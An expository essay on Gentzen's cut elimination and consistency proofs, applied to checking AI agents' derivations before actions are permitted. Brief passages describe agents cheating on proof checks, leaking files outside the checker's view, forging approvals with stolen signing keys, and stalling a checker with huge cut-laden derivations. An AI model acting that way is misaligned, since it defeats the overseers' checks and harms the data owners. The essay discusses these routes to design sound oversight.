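# Cut elimination, consistency proofs and the certification of AI reasoning

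## What a consistency proof says, and what a safety certificate would have to say

A consistency proof is a mathematical argument that the rules of a formal system never lead to a contradiction. The German mathematician David Hilbert started a research programme in the 1920s to find such proofs. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen, a younger member of Hilbert's school, developed the subject's central technique, which is to rewrite derivations until they no longer use the cut rule. This rule lets a derivation use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion. In pure logic, a derivation without cuts plainly cannot end in a contradiction. Gentzen then extended the method to arithmetic.

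The technique may now have a second use. Language models write long formal derivations, and ordinary programs check them. Someone who wants an AI system to act only when its reasoning passes such a check needs assurance that the rules behind the check are consistent and do not allow an action that nobody meant to permit. Whether proofs in Gentzen's tradition can provide that assurance depends on what they establish.

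### Formal systems and derivations

A formal system consists of a language of formulas, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A derivation is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A machine can therefore always check whether a given sequence is a derivation. Determining whether a given formula has a derivation is much harder, and for many systems no procedure can do it.

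Suppose that an AI agent runs errands in a company's file store, and that it may release a file to outsiders only if it supplies a derivation that the release is permitted. The store holds three files: minutes, payroll and keys (the company's passwords). The policy has two axioms for every file f, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

- approved(f) → release(f)
- personal(f) → ¬release(f)

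Two more axioms record facts: approved(minutes) and personal(payroll). The rules are those of classical logic, among them modus ponens, by which B follows from A and A → B. To release the minutes, the agent submits three lines:

1. approved(minutes), an axiom
2. approved(minutes) → release(minutes), an axiom
3. release(minutes), from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens

### Consistency, soundness and explosion

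A system is consistent if it never derives both a formula A and its negation ¬A. It is sound if every formula it derives is true under its intended meaning. Soundness implies consistency, because A and ¬A are never both true, so the easiest kind of consistency proof shows that the system is sound.

*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) works through a consistency proof for a small system, arithmetic without "for all" or "there is". Every term, such as (5 + 7), has a value that anyone can compute. Calculation therefore settles whether an equation is true or false, and truth tables settle the formulas built from equations. Each axiom, such as t + 0 = t, is true whatever number t stands for, and modus ponens applied to true formulas yields only true formulas. By induction on the length of derivations, every formula in every derivation is true. The formula ¬0 = 0 is false, so no derivation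 ends in it.

The same argument works for the file store. Let "approved" and "release" hold only of the minutes, and "personal" only of the payroll. All the axioms are then true and the rules preserve truth, so no contradiction is derivable. Any interpretation that makes the axioms true is enough to prove consistency, even if the company intended a different one.

That freedom is also why consistency does not imply soundness. Suppose a clerk enters approved(keys) by mistake. The policy is still consistent, because every axiom is true if we let "approved" and "release" also hold of the keys. But the agent can now derive release(keys) even though nobody approved releasing them.

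If the clerk enters approved(payroll) instead, the damage is of another kind. The first axiom now yields release(payroll) and the second yields ¬release(payroll). From these two, any formula B follows:

1. release(payroll) or B, because "A or B" holds whenever A does
2. ¬release(payroll), already derived
3. B, because line 2 excludes the first alternative in line 1

If B is release(keys), one wrong entry about the payroll opens every file in the store. Logicians call this explosion. It holds in both classical logic and intuitionistic logic, the stricter constructive logic on which several access-control systems rest. Paraconsistent logics avoid it by giving up one of the steps. Once a system has exploded, its checker can work perfectly and still rule out no conclusion, so consistency is the minimum requirement for the rules.

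### What Hilbert wanted

In 1900 Hilbert put a consistency proof for the axioms of arithmetic second on a list of 23 open problems. His programme proper dates from 1921 and was a reply to L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl, who objected that classical mathematics reasons about infinite totalities as if they were given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* describes two steps. Mathematicians would first write all of classical mathematics as a formal system, so that its proofs became derivations, which are finite strings of signs. They would then prove, by reasoning about those strings, that none of them ends in a contradiction. This second argument had to be "finitary", meaning it could use only elementary operations on concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, and no completed infinity. The restriction was meant to ensure that even a critic of infinite mathematics would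 have to accept the result. Many later logicians identify finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory of computable functions.

Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". Hilbert later answered by dividing formulas into "real" ones, which a calculation can verify, and "ideal" ones, which need no direct meaning. If a proof using ideal formulas led to a false real formula, say 7 + 5 = 13, the system could also prove ¬(7 + 5 = 13) by doing the sum, which would be a contradiction. So a consistent system that can do sums proves no false sums.

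This is a good argument, but it gets from consistency to truth only where the system can itself refute false statements. The file store cannot refute the false entry approved(keys), because nothing in the policy yields ¬approved(keys), so the clerk's mistake never produces a contradiction. Most of the facts that matter in overseeing an AI system are probably like this.

### Gödel's second theorem

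By 1928 Hilbert was telling the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. They had not. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal systems, and the second concerns consistency proofs. It applies to a system F on these conditions:

- F is consistent, and a mechanical procedure decides what its axioms are.
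- F contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own derivations, coded as numbers. The standard proofs need roughly the strength of PRA.
- The formula Con(F), which expresses in arithmetic that F is consistent, rests on a formula Prov ("has a derivation in F") that meets the derivability conditions.

Then F has no derivation of Con(F).

The derivability conditions are usually given in a form due to Martin Löb, whose theorem bears on whether a system can trust its own derivations. If F derives A, it must derive Prov(A). It must also derive the formal counterpart of that fact, Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), and that provability respects modus ponens, Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem fails without some such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of J. Barkley Rosser's definition of provability, in which a derivation of a formula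 counts only if no derivation with a smaller code number refutes the same formula. If F is consistent, this definition picks out the same formulas as the ordinary one, but F can derive its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense.

The theorem was decisive for Hilbert once logicians saw that, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof theory* (1998) puts it, finitary reasoning fits inside a small fragment of arithmetic. If that fragment could prove arithmetic consistent, arithmetic could too, which the theorem rules out. The theorem still allows a consistency proof that uses assumptions F does not contain. Gentzen's 1936 proof for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, is one.

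The theorem also gives a sharper example of a consistent system that is not sound. PA does not derive Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent system, which derives the falsehood that PA is inconsistent.

None of this applies to the file store, because its policy contains no arithmetic. Gödel's theorem may not apply to a narrow policy language, but it will apply to a general-purpose logic in which a model can write mathematics.

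### Proposing and checking

In this arrangement, a learned reasoner, meaning a trained model whose reasoning is not defined by a list of rules, proposes a derivation. The action or claim goes through only if a trusted checker accepts the derivation. For this purpose, nobody needs to trust the model or know how it found the derivation.

Computer security used this design long before language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating system publishes a safety policy, an untrusted source supplies a program with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applies the idea to requests for access. Its logic has no decision procedure, so users must submit the proof themselves.

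The labour is divided this way because checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Garg (2007), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*, points out that deciding whether a policy allows a request is NP-complete (in general, intractable for large cases) even in classical propositional logic, and undecidable in the richer logic that Garg uses. Checking a derivation takes time proportional to its length. The requester also usually already has the grounds for its request, whereas the program guarding the resource would have to search through every possible reason to grant access.

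*A Proof-Carrying File System*, by Garg and Pfenning, describes a working Linux file system close to the running example. Administrators write policies as logical formulas and sign them. A user who wants a file constructs a derivation of the permission from those formulas, by any means, including a search tool that the system does not trust. A small trusted verifier checks the derivation and the signatures, then issues a signed token that the file system can read about a hundred times faster than the derivation. Permissions can lapse between the check and the use, so the verifier writes any conditions about time or system state into the token, and the file system tests them at each access.

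Recent work makes a language model the requester. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a user asks an agent to tidy project notes by deleting drafts older than 30 days. The agent proposes to delete a 52-day-old file that belongs to the user and lies within the permitted area, so the deletion meets the conditions. It then proposes to delete a shared design document as if it were a draft. The runtime blocks that step and returns the failed condition to the agent, which has to plan again.

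The same arrangement works for claims as well as actions. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for mathematics that a program can check. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, though no one could have read it through in that time. The certificate covers four points separately: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

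### Five claims that a certificate can run together

A certificate for the file store would have to be at least as careful. "The agent's releases are formally verified" could mean any of the following:

1. The policy calculus is consistent.
2. The calculus has no derivation of release(keys).
3. The checking program accepts only derivations that follow the rules of the calculus.
4. The formulas mean what the company intended by them.
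5. The agent behaves well.

The later sections take these claims in turn, and only one of them implies another. An inconsistent classical system derives everything, so a proof that release(keys) has no derivation is also a consistency proof. But a consistent system can still derive release(keys), as the clerk's entry about the keys showed, and an overseer usually wants to know that particular conclusions can't be derived. For this reason, *Tether* (2026), a system that monitors AI agents against formal policies, treats the policy itself as a likely source of error. Its users can state an invariant, for instance that secret data never reaches the agent's context. A language model then looks for either a Lean proof that the invariant holds over runs of any length or a candidate counterexample.

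Proofs about a calculus are about a mathematical object, but a program does the checking, and even its kernel, the small core that decides what to accept, can have faults. Other parts must be trusted too. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) uses language-model agents to write proofs about the timing of real-time software in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. It does not accept an agent's claim that a proof is complete, or a successful compilation, as evidence, because the agent may have cheated. It also compares the files before and after to catch changes outside the proof. Its list of trusted parts includes the kernel, the compiler, the permitted proof commands, the libraries, a plugin and the auditing script. A proof about the checker itself also rests on assumptions. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports such a proof, which assumes that a set theory is consistent.

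Meaning is harder to check by machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless because no proof of a false statement would compile. A slip that made the statement too weak would be worse, because a proof of it could pass. The same post reports that around 38 of the 290 results OpenAI had recently published with Lean code came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed could easily have assumed so. In the file store, approved(f) might mean that the owner approved this version of the file, or some version of it last year, and the calculus works equally well with either meaning.

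The checker examines only what the agent submits, so an agent that can read the payroll could paste it into an e-mail without requesting a release and break no rule of the calculus. The premises can also be forged. Garg and Pfenning assume that administrators keep their signing keys secure, but an agent that obtained a key could write its own approvals and submit valid derivations from them.

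## Removing cuts from derivations in pure logic

The consistency proofs so far relied on finding an interpretation that makes every axiom true. Gentzen instead looked only at the derivations themselves. Modus ponens makes this difficult because it can use a formula that does not appear in the conclusion, as the file store's derivation of release(minutes) did with approved(minutes). We therefore can't rule out a derivation of a contradiction by checking what its last step could be. That step could be modus ponens from any formula A together with "A implies a contradiction", and there are infinitely many choices for A.

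Gentzen designed a calculus in which only one rule, the cut, lets a formula in the premises disappear entirely from the conclusion. He then showed that anything derivable with the rule can be derived without it, and called this result his Hauptsatz, or main theorem. Buss (1998), in *An Introduction to Proof Theory*, calls cut elimination "arguably the central theorem of proof theory".

### The calculus LK

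Gentzen introduced the calculus in a 1935 paper, translated into English as *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (Gentzen 1969). He had started with natural deduction, a calculus close to the way mathematicians argue, which lets one make assumptions and later discharge them. It suited classical logic badly, because he had to add the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") as a separate axiom. So he devised a second calculus, LK, whose lines are sequents.

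A sequent such as A, B ⊢ C, D means that if every formula on the left holds, at least one formula on the right holds. Either side may be empty. ⊢ C means that C holds without assumptions, and A, B ⊢ means that A and B cannot both hold. The empty sequent, ⊢, is false because it has no assumption that could fail and no formula on the right that could hold.

The only axioms are the sequents A ⊢ A. In the rules below, Γ, Δ, Π and Λ stand for any lists of formulas, including empty ones. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (one or both) and ∀x means "for all x".

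| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | Γ ⊢ Δ | A, Γ ⊢ Δ, or Γ ⊢ Δ, A |
| Contraction, left | A, A, Γ ⊢ Δ | A, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| Contraction, right | Γ ⊢ Δ, A, A | Γ ⊢ Δ, A |
| Exchange | Γ ⊢ Δ | the same formulas in another order on either side |
| ∧-left | A, Γ ⊢ Δ, or B, Γ ⊢ Δ | A∧B, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| ∧-right | Γ ⊢ Δ, A and Γ ⊢ Δ, B | Γ ⊢ Δ, A∧B |
| ∨-left | A, Γ ⊢ Δ and B, Γ ⊢ Δ | A∨B, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| ∨-right | Γ ⊢ Δ, A, or Γ ⊢ Δ, B | Γ ⊢ Δ, A∨B |
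| ¬-left | Γ ⊢ Δ, A | ¬A, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| ¬-right | A, Γ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ Δ, ¬A |
| ∀-left | A(t), Γ ⊢ Δ | ∀x A(x), Γ ⊢ Δ |
| ∀-right | Γ ⊢ Δ, A(a) | Γ ⊢ Δ, ∀x A(x) |
| Cut | Γ ⊢ Δ, A and A, Π ⊢ Λ | Γ, Π ⊢ Δ, Λ |

The structural rules (weakening, contraction and exchange) only manage the lists of formulas. In LK, each logical symbol, including → and "there is", has a right rule for establishing a formula and a left rule for using one.

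The rule ∀-right requires that the variable a not occur in the conclusion. Otherwise one could derive approved(a) ⊢ ∀x approved(x) from approved(a) ⊢ approved(a), and so infer that all files are approved because one is.

### One cut, from start to finish

The following derivation of p∧q ⊢ q∨r uses an unnecessary lemma. It first swaps the two halves of p∧q to get q∧p, then derives q∨r from q∧p.

1. q ⊢ q, an axiom
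2. p∧q ⊢ q, from line 1 by ∧-left
3. p ⊢ p, an axiom
4. p∧q ⊢ p, from line 3 by ∧-left
5. p∧q ⊢ q∧p, from lines 2 and 4 by ∧-right
6. q ⊢ q, an axiom
7. q ⊢ q∨r, from line 6 by ∨-right
8. q∧p ⊢ q∨r, from line 7 by ∧-left
9. p∧q ⊢ q∨r, from lines 5 and 8 by a cut on q∧p

The derivation of line 5 builds q∧p from q and p, but the derivation of line 8 uses only the q in q∧p, so the conjunction is unnecessary. A cut on q alone joins line 2, p∧q ⊢ q, to line 7, q ⊢ q∨r, and gives the same conclusion without lines 3, 4, 5 and 8.

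The rule ∨-right derives the new cut's right-hand premise, q ⊢ q∨r, from the axiom q ⊢ q. It does not change the q on the left, so the cut can come before it. Cutting p∧q ⊢ q against q ⊢ q gives p∧q ⊢ q, and ∨-right then gives p∧q ⊢ q∨r.

By now the cut does nothing at all, because its conclusion is the same as its left-hand premise. Deleting it leaves a derivation without cuts:

1. q ⊢ q, an axiom
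2. p∧q ⊢ q, by ∧-left
3. p∧q ⊢ q∨r, by ∨-right

### Why the procedure always ends

The general theorem follows if we can remove the cut from any derivation whose only cut is its last step. In a derivation with many cuts, we start with a cut that has none above it, remove it and work downwards. Two numbers measure how much work remains in removing a cut. The first is the degree of the cut formula, which is the number of logical symbols in it, so q∧p has degree 1 and q has degree 0. The second is the combined height of the two derivations that the cut joins.

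If one premise of a cut is an axiom A ⊢ A, the other premise is already the conclusion, so the cut can be removed. If weakening introduced the cut formula, the conclusion follows by further weakening from the sequent before that step, and the derivation of the other premise is not needed.

If the last rule above one premise of the cut does not act on the cut formula, the cut moves above that rule, as it moved above ∨-right in the example. The degree stays the same and the height falls. If the rule has two premises, the cut may be needed in both branches, which means copying the derivation of the cut's other premise.

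In the remaining case, the last rule on each side introduced the cut formula. Cuts on the parts of that formula then replace the original cut. A cut on A∧B becomes one smaller cut, and a cut on A → B becomes two. For ∀x A(x), the left-hand derivation inferred ∀x A(x) from A(a), and the right-hand one used some instance A(t). Because a was arbitrary, the left-hand derivation stays correct when t replaces a throughout, and a cut on A(t) can then replace the cut on ∀x A(x). The term t may be long, but terms contain no logical symbols, so A(t) has a lower degree than ∀x A(x). In a logic that also quantifies over properties, the degree may not fall, because a substitution can bring in formulas of any degree.

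The smaller cuts may sit beneath much taller derivations than the cut they replaced. The procedure still ends, because degree takes priority over height. If we write each cut as a pair (degree, height), a cut might go from (2, 9) to (2, 8) and then to (1, 5000). The height can fall only finitely many times before the degree must fall, and the degree can also fall only finitely many times. Logicians call this argument a double induction. To show that we can remove a cut, we assume that we can remove every cut of lower degree, whatever its height, and every cut of the same degree and lower height.

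Contraction breaks the argument as it stands. Suppose the left premise of a cut is Γ ⊢ A, and the right premise A, Π ⊢ Λ came by contraction from A, A, Π ⊢ Λ. Moving the cut above the contraction takes two cuts, one below the other, because there are two copies of A to remove. The upper cut has a lower height than the original, so the induction covers it. The lower cut has the same degree as the original, and the derivation of one of its premises is the result of removing the upper cut. That derivation could be very tall, so the induction may not cover the lower cut.

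Gentzen avoided this problem with a rule called mix, which deletes every copy of the formula at once. From p ⊢ q and q, r, q ⊢ s, a mix on q gives p, r ⊢ s. In the awkward case, a single mix against A, A, Π ⊢ Λ replaces both cuts, and its height is lower. Any cut can be written as a mix followed by weakenings and exchanges that restore the extra copies the mix deleted. Gentzen could therefore replace all the cuts with mixes and then eliminate the mixes. He counted how many consecutive sequents above the mix contain the formula, rather than using height, but the induction has the same structure.

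*Cut elimination in sequent calculi with implicit contraction* handles contraction without mix, by a method that resembles one in Gentzen's 1938 consistency proof for arithmetic. It conjectures that Gentzen first proved the Hauptsatz this way in 1933, so mix may have been a later addition. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a compact modern proof for intuitionistic logic. The proof uses degree and height much as above, though it measures degree by how deeply the logical symbols are nested. It treats the formulas on the left of a sequent as a set, so duplicates merge without a contraction rule.

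### What a cut-free derivation can contain

In every rule except cut, each formula in a premise either survives in the conclusion or becomes part of a larger formula there. Contraction deletes one copy of a formula but leaves another. Every formula in a cut-free derivation is therefore part of some formula in the last line, which is called the subformula property. With quantifiers, the property holds up to substitution of terms, so A(t) counts as part of ∀x A(x). Gentzen described cut-free derivations as "not roundabout". For instance, a cut-free derivation of p∧q ⊢ q∨r can contain only p, q, r, p∧q and q∨r, so it cannot use the lemma q∧p.

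Consistency follows in a few lines. Suppose LK had derivations of both ⊢ A and ⊢ ¬A. From ⊢ A, the rule ¬-left gives ¬A ⊢, and a cut with ⊢ ¬A gives the empty sequent. By the Hauptsatz, the empty sequent would then have a cut-free derivation as well. But it is not an axiom, and no rule except cut can have it as a conclusion:

- Weakening leaves the formula that it added.
- Contraction leaves one of the two copies.
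- Exchange leaves all the formulas it started with.
- Each logical rule leaves the formula that it built.

So the empty sequent has no derivation, and LK is consistent.

Gentzen called the consistency of pure logic "a trivial consequence" of the Hauptsatz. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann's 1928 textbook already contained the result, which has an easy proof by interpretation in a world with a single object, where truth tables settle every formula. Gentzen's longer proof is still useful because it also gives the subformula property, and because its method extends to theories that have no such easy interpretation. In the same paper, Gentzen used a sharper form of the theorem to prove the consistency of arithmetic without induction axioms. The proof of the Hauptsatz only rearranges finite trees and counts with whole numbers, so it can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, and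 Hilbert would have accepted it as finitary.

The consistency of LK means that it cannot derive a contradiction from no assumptions. A policy's axioms would go on the left of ⊢, and they may contradict each other, as they did after the clerk entered approved(payroll). LK then correctly derives a sequent with those axioms on the left and nothing on the right.

Looking at possible last steps can also show that formulas other than contradictions have no derivation. Gentzen's calculus LJ, for intuitionistic logic, is LK with at most one formula allowed on the right. Suppose LJ could derive ⊢ p∨¬p. Since the empty sequent has no derivation, the last step of a cut-free derivation would have to be ∨-right, from ⊢ p or ⊢ ¬p. No rule can produce ⊢ p. The sequent ⊢ ¬p could only come from p ⊢, which could only come from p, p ⊢ by contraction, and so on without ever reaching an axiom. So intuitionistic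 logic does not derive the law of excluded middle.

LK can derive p∨¬p because it allows more than one formula on the right of a sequent. Applying ¬-right to p ⊢ p gives ⊢ p, ¬p. Two uses of ∨-right turn both formulas into p∨¬p, and contraction merges them into one.

For logic without quantifiers, Gentzen turned this kind of search into a decision procedure. He showed that no sequent in the derivation needs more than three copies of a formula on either side. For p∧q ⊢ q∨r, there are five possible formulas, and each can appear zero to three times on each side, which gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequents if we ignore order. A program can mark the axioms among them, then repeatedly mark whatever follows from marked sequents by a rule, until there is nothing new to mark. Any sequent still unmarked has no derivation. With quantifiers, the t in A(t) can be any term, so there is no finite list to search.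 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed soon afterwards that no procedure can decide full predicate logic.

### Detours and programs

Natural deduction has a counterpart of the Hauptsatz. For each logical symbol, an introduction rule establishes a formula and an elimination rule uses it. For example, introduction derives A∧B from A and B, and elimination derives A from A∧B. Gentzen thought of the introductions as definitions of the symbols, so that an elimination may use a formula only in the sense that its introduction gave it. If that is right, introducing a formula and eliminating it in the next step gains nothing.

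Deriving A and B, forming A∧B and then extracting A is a detour, because the original derivation of A would have been enough. A detour through implication derives B from the assumption A, concludes A → B, and then applies this to a separate derivation of A. Replacing the assumption A with that derivation wherever it occurs removes the detour. Removing detours until none is left is called normalisation. In 1965, the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz published the theorem that this is always possible. Manuscripts discovered much later contain Gentzen's own proof for the intuitionistic case.

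Normalising a derivation is the same process as running a program. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, named after Haskell Curry and William Howard, a formula is a type of data and a derivation of it is a program of that type. A derivation of A → B is a function that takes a value of type A and returns one of type B. A derivation of A ∧ B is a pair, and a derivation of A ∨ B is a value with a tag showing whether it has type A or type B.

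The cut from the worked example then becomes a small computation. The derivation of p∧q ⊢ q∧p is a program that takes a pair x and returns the pair (second x, first x). The derivation of q∧p ⊢ q∨r takes a pair y and returns left(first y), where "left" is the tag. The cut feeds the output of one program into the other:

1. left(first y), where y is (second x, first x)
2. left(first (second x, first x)), after substituting for y
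3. left(second x), after taking the first member of the pair

The last line is the cut-free derivation written as a program that takes q out of p∧q and tags it. The computation threw away "first x", just as cut elimination threw away the derivation of p∧q ⊢ p.

In a simple typed language of this kind, consistency corresponds to the fact that no program has the type that represents a contradiction. Every program halts and returns a value in the form its type requires, such as a pair or a tagged value. The type that represents a contradiction has no values, so a program of that type would have nothing to return.

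Lean is based on a much richer version of the same idea. It stores each derivation as a program, which its kernel checks. Aryal explains that Lean's command "have" is a cut. To derive a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, for example, one can first write "have a ≤ c" and then use that claim. Lean turns this into a function applied to an argument. Eliminating the cut means replacing each use of the claim with its derivation.

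### How large the result can be

Cut elimination moves a lemma that is used once to the place where it is used, and makes two copies of a lemma that is used twice. In a chain of 30 lemmas, where each after the first uses the previous one twice, this produces 2^29 copies of the first lemma, or about 537 million.

The growth is worse than this single exponential when the lemmas are themselves implications, because substituting one of them can create a new detour. *On the computational complexity of cut-reduction* (2007) works in rounds, each of which lowers the complexity of the remaining cuts. A round can raise the height of a derivation from h to 2^h, so the paper bounds the height after n rounds by a tower of n twos with the original height on top.

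Samuel Buss's *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (2012) states the bound for LK in terms of size. An atomic formula has depth 0, and each layer of logical symbols adds 1. If a derivation's cut formulas have depth at most d, and its branches have at most h steps, not counting structural rules, then there is a cut-free derivation whose size is at most a tower of d + 1 twos with h on top. For h = 5 and d = 2 (cut rank 3 if atomic formulas count as rank 1), the bound is 2^(2^(2^5)), or 2^(2^32), which has about 1.3 billion digits.

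Around 1980, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that some derivations do grow like this. Buss presents the idea behind such examples with a predicate I and two assumptions, that I(0) holds and that I(x) → I(x+1) for every x. The task is to derive I(N) for some enormous N without induction. The plain method derives I(1), I(2) and so on, which takes N steps.

A lemma gives a shorter derivation. Let J(x) mean "for every y, if I(y) then I(y + 2^x)". J(0) holds because 2^0 is 1. If J(x) holds, so does J(x+1), because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). J therefore has the same two properties as I, and taking y to be 0 in J(x) gives I(2^x). We can repeat the construction with J in place of I, and so on. Five levels reach I(65,536), and six reach I(2^65,536), where 2^65,536 has 19,729 digits. The height of the derivation grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

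A cut-free derivation has no such shortcut and must use the assumption I(x) → I(x+1) separately for every number below N. If it left out some number n, we could let I hold for the numbers up to n and no others. Everything the derivation used would then be true and its conclusion would be false, which is impossible. So the cut-free derivation has at least N steps. Orevkov's original examples gave a tower about a quarter as high as the depth d of the cut formulas. Buss raised this to d minus a small constant, which nearly matches the upper bound and refutes a published claim that a tower half as high always suffices.

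George Boolos (1984) gave a more concrete example in *Don't eliminate cut*. He constructed a formula that has a natural deduction derivation of fewer than 3,280 characters. A derivation of the same formula takes more than 2^128 characters (about 3.4 × 10^38) with the tableau methods that many logic courses teach, which are closely related to cut-free systems. Boolos argued that modus ponens lets us use what we have already proved, and that giving this up can make an easy derivation physically impossible to write down.

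Most derivations are nothing like these examples. Depth is a crude measure, and finer measures give much lower towers of exponentials. Buss reports bounds by Wenhui Zhang and Philipp Gerhardy that depend on how often the cut formulas switch from "for all" and "and" to "there is" and "or", or back. *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking* (2015) instead measures the interaction between the two sides of a cut, and lowers the older estimates by several exponentials on average.

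Aryal measured the effect on about 143,000 real derivations from mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics in Lean, and about 26,000 from a sample of OpenAI's AI-written library. A program computed the exact size of each cut-free form without writing it out, by storing every repeated part only once. A few proofs in mathlib contain hundreds of nested cuts, and their cut-free forms are between 2^300 and 2^450 times larger than the originals. But in every collection, removing all the cuts would less than double the size of at least 97.7% of the proofs. Three quarters of the cuts in mathlib are used only once, so they organise a proof without shortening it.

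The cut-free form is smaller for 40% of the AI-written proofs and 13% of those in mathlib, as in the worked example. These figures count only the cuts inside each proof and leave citations of library theorems in place. Expanding those citations as well could increase the size much more.

### Normalising every derivation, or proving the theorem once

Suppose an overseer tries to use the Hauptsatz to protect a checker by having it rewrite every derivation from an untrusted model into cut-free form before accepting it. A hostile agent could deliberately stall the checker by submitting a derivation of Boolos's formula that uses cuts. The derivation takes only a page or two of symbols, but the checker would never finish expanding it.

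The other plan is to prove once that every derivation in the calculus has a cut-free counterpart, and then to check each submission without removing its cuts. The theorem is enough to establish consistency. In the usual consistency proof, which Zach (2024) describes in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, a procedure turns any derivation into a simple form, and a separate argument shows that no derivation in simple form ends in a contradiction. As Zach points out, the procedure only has to work for hypothetical derivations of a contradiction, and because none exist, it never has to be run.

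If a contradiction had a derivation, it would also have a cut-free one, perhaps with more symbols than anyone could write. The argument about last steps rules out cut-free derivations of a contradiction, whatever their size. So no derivation that follows the rules of the calculus can end in a contradiction, even if a model wrote it and it runs to millions of lines.

The proof depends on the exact form of those rules. Gentzen noted that one could replace many of the logical rules of LK with extra axioms, such as A∧B ⊢ B and B ⊢ B∨C. The new calculus derives the same sequents, but the Hauptsatz is false for it, since it can derive p∧q ⊢ q∨r only by a cut between p∧q ⊢ q and q ⊢ q∨r. It is still consistent, because consistency depends only on which sequents have derivations.

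Gentzen proved that LK, natural deduction and a Hilbert-style calculus derive the same formulas, so the consistency of LK carries over to the other two. This is useful for a checker that works with modus ponens, like the one for the file store. If a checker has a further rule, whoever certifies it must do more, such as showing that LK already derives whatever the rule yields or that one can still remove cuts when the rule is present.

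Normalising an individual derivation can still be worthwhile. The nine-line derivation established p∧q ⊢ p as an intermediate step, and its cut-free form shows that the conclusion never depended on it. An overseer could likewise find out which of the approvals cited in a request are ones the release depends on. If the derivations resemble those that Aryal measured, the expansion will usually be small.

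## Extending the method to arithmetic

The Hauptsatz covers pure logic, but an overseer needs induction to prove claims about runs of any length. For example, the overseer can prove that an agent never reads the payroll by showing that the agent has not read it at the start and that no step changes this. Peano arithmetic (PA) allows such reasoning. It has axioms for 0, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, and an induction principle for every formula A in its language: if A(0) holds, and A(n+1) holds whenever A(n) does, then A holds for every number.

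### Why the Hauptsatz is not enough

By 1935 Gentzen had proved that arithmetic without induction is consistent, so induction was the remaining obstacle. In a sequent calculus, induction is a rule: from A(a), Γ ⊢ Δ, A(a+1), infer A(0), Γ ⊢ Δ, A(t). The variable a must not occur in Γ, Δ or A(0), and t can be any term.

In pure logic, we can replace a cut on B∧C with a cut on B or C, because the rule ∧-right derives B∧C from B and C. When the cut formula A(t) comes from induction, no smaller cuts can replace the original, because the rule derives A(t) from A(0) through other instances of A rather than from the parts of A(t).

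If t is a definite number, we can remove the induction in another way. For t = 3, substituting 0, 1 and 2 for a in the derivation of the premise gives derivations of A(0) ⊢ A(1), A(1) ⊢ A(2) and A(2) ⊢ A(3), and two cuts join them into A(0) ⊢ A(3). But the new cuts have the same degree as a cut on A(3), and for t = 1,000,000 there are 999,999 of them. The double induction that proved the Hauptsatz fails here because the height grows while the degree stays the same. If t contains a variable, we can't use this method, since we don't know how many copies to make.

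No procedure can eliminate all cuts from every derivation in PA, because some theorems need induction on a formula more complicated than the theorem itself, and only a cut can then remove that formula from the conclusion. Gentzen took on the narrower task of simplifying supposed derivations of a contradiction, which required a measure that decreases even when a simplification replaces one step with a million.

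### Ordinals below ε₀

The ordinals extend the sequence of whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal above all finite towers of ω's is ε₀.

Every ordinal below ε₀ except 0 is a finite sum of powers of ω whose exponents never increase from left to right. The exponents are smaller ordinals, written in the same way. This is the Cantor normal form. Since ω^0 is 1, the number 3 is ω^0 + ω^0 + ω^0, and ω·2 + 1 is ω^1 + ω^1 + ω^0. To compare two ordinals, we read both from the left until they differ. The one with the larger exponent at that point is larger, and if one sum simply runs out, the longer one is larger. For example:

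- ω^ω is larger than ω^5·9 + ω^4, because the leading exponent ω is larger than 5.
- ω²·3 + ω·7 is larger than ω²·3 + ω·6 + 1000. The two agree as far as the sixth ω, after which the first has another ω and the second has only ones.
- ω^(ω+1) is larger than ω^ω·1000 + ω^5, because ω+1 is larger than ω.

These notations are finite objects that a short program can compare. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, shows this by writing them as nested lists. The empty list `[]` is 0, `[[]]` is 1, `[[[]]]` is ω and `[[[]], []]` is ω+1.

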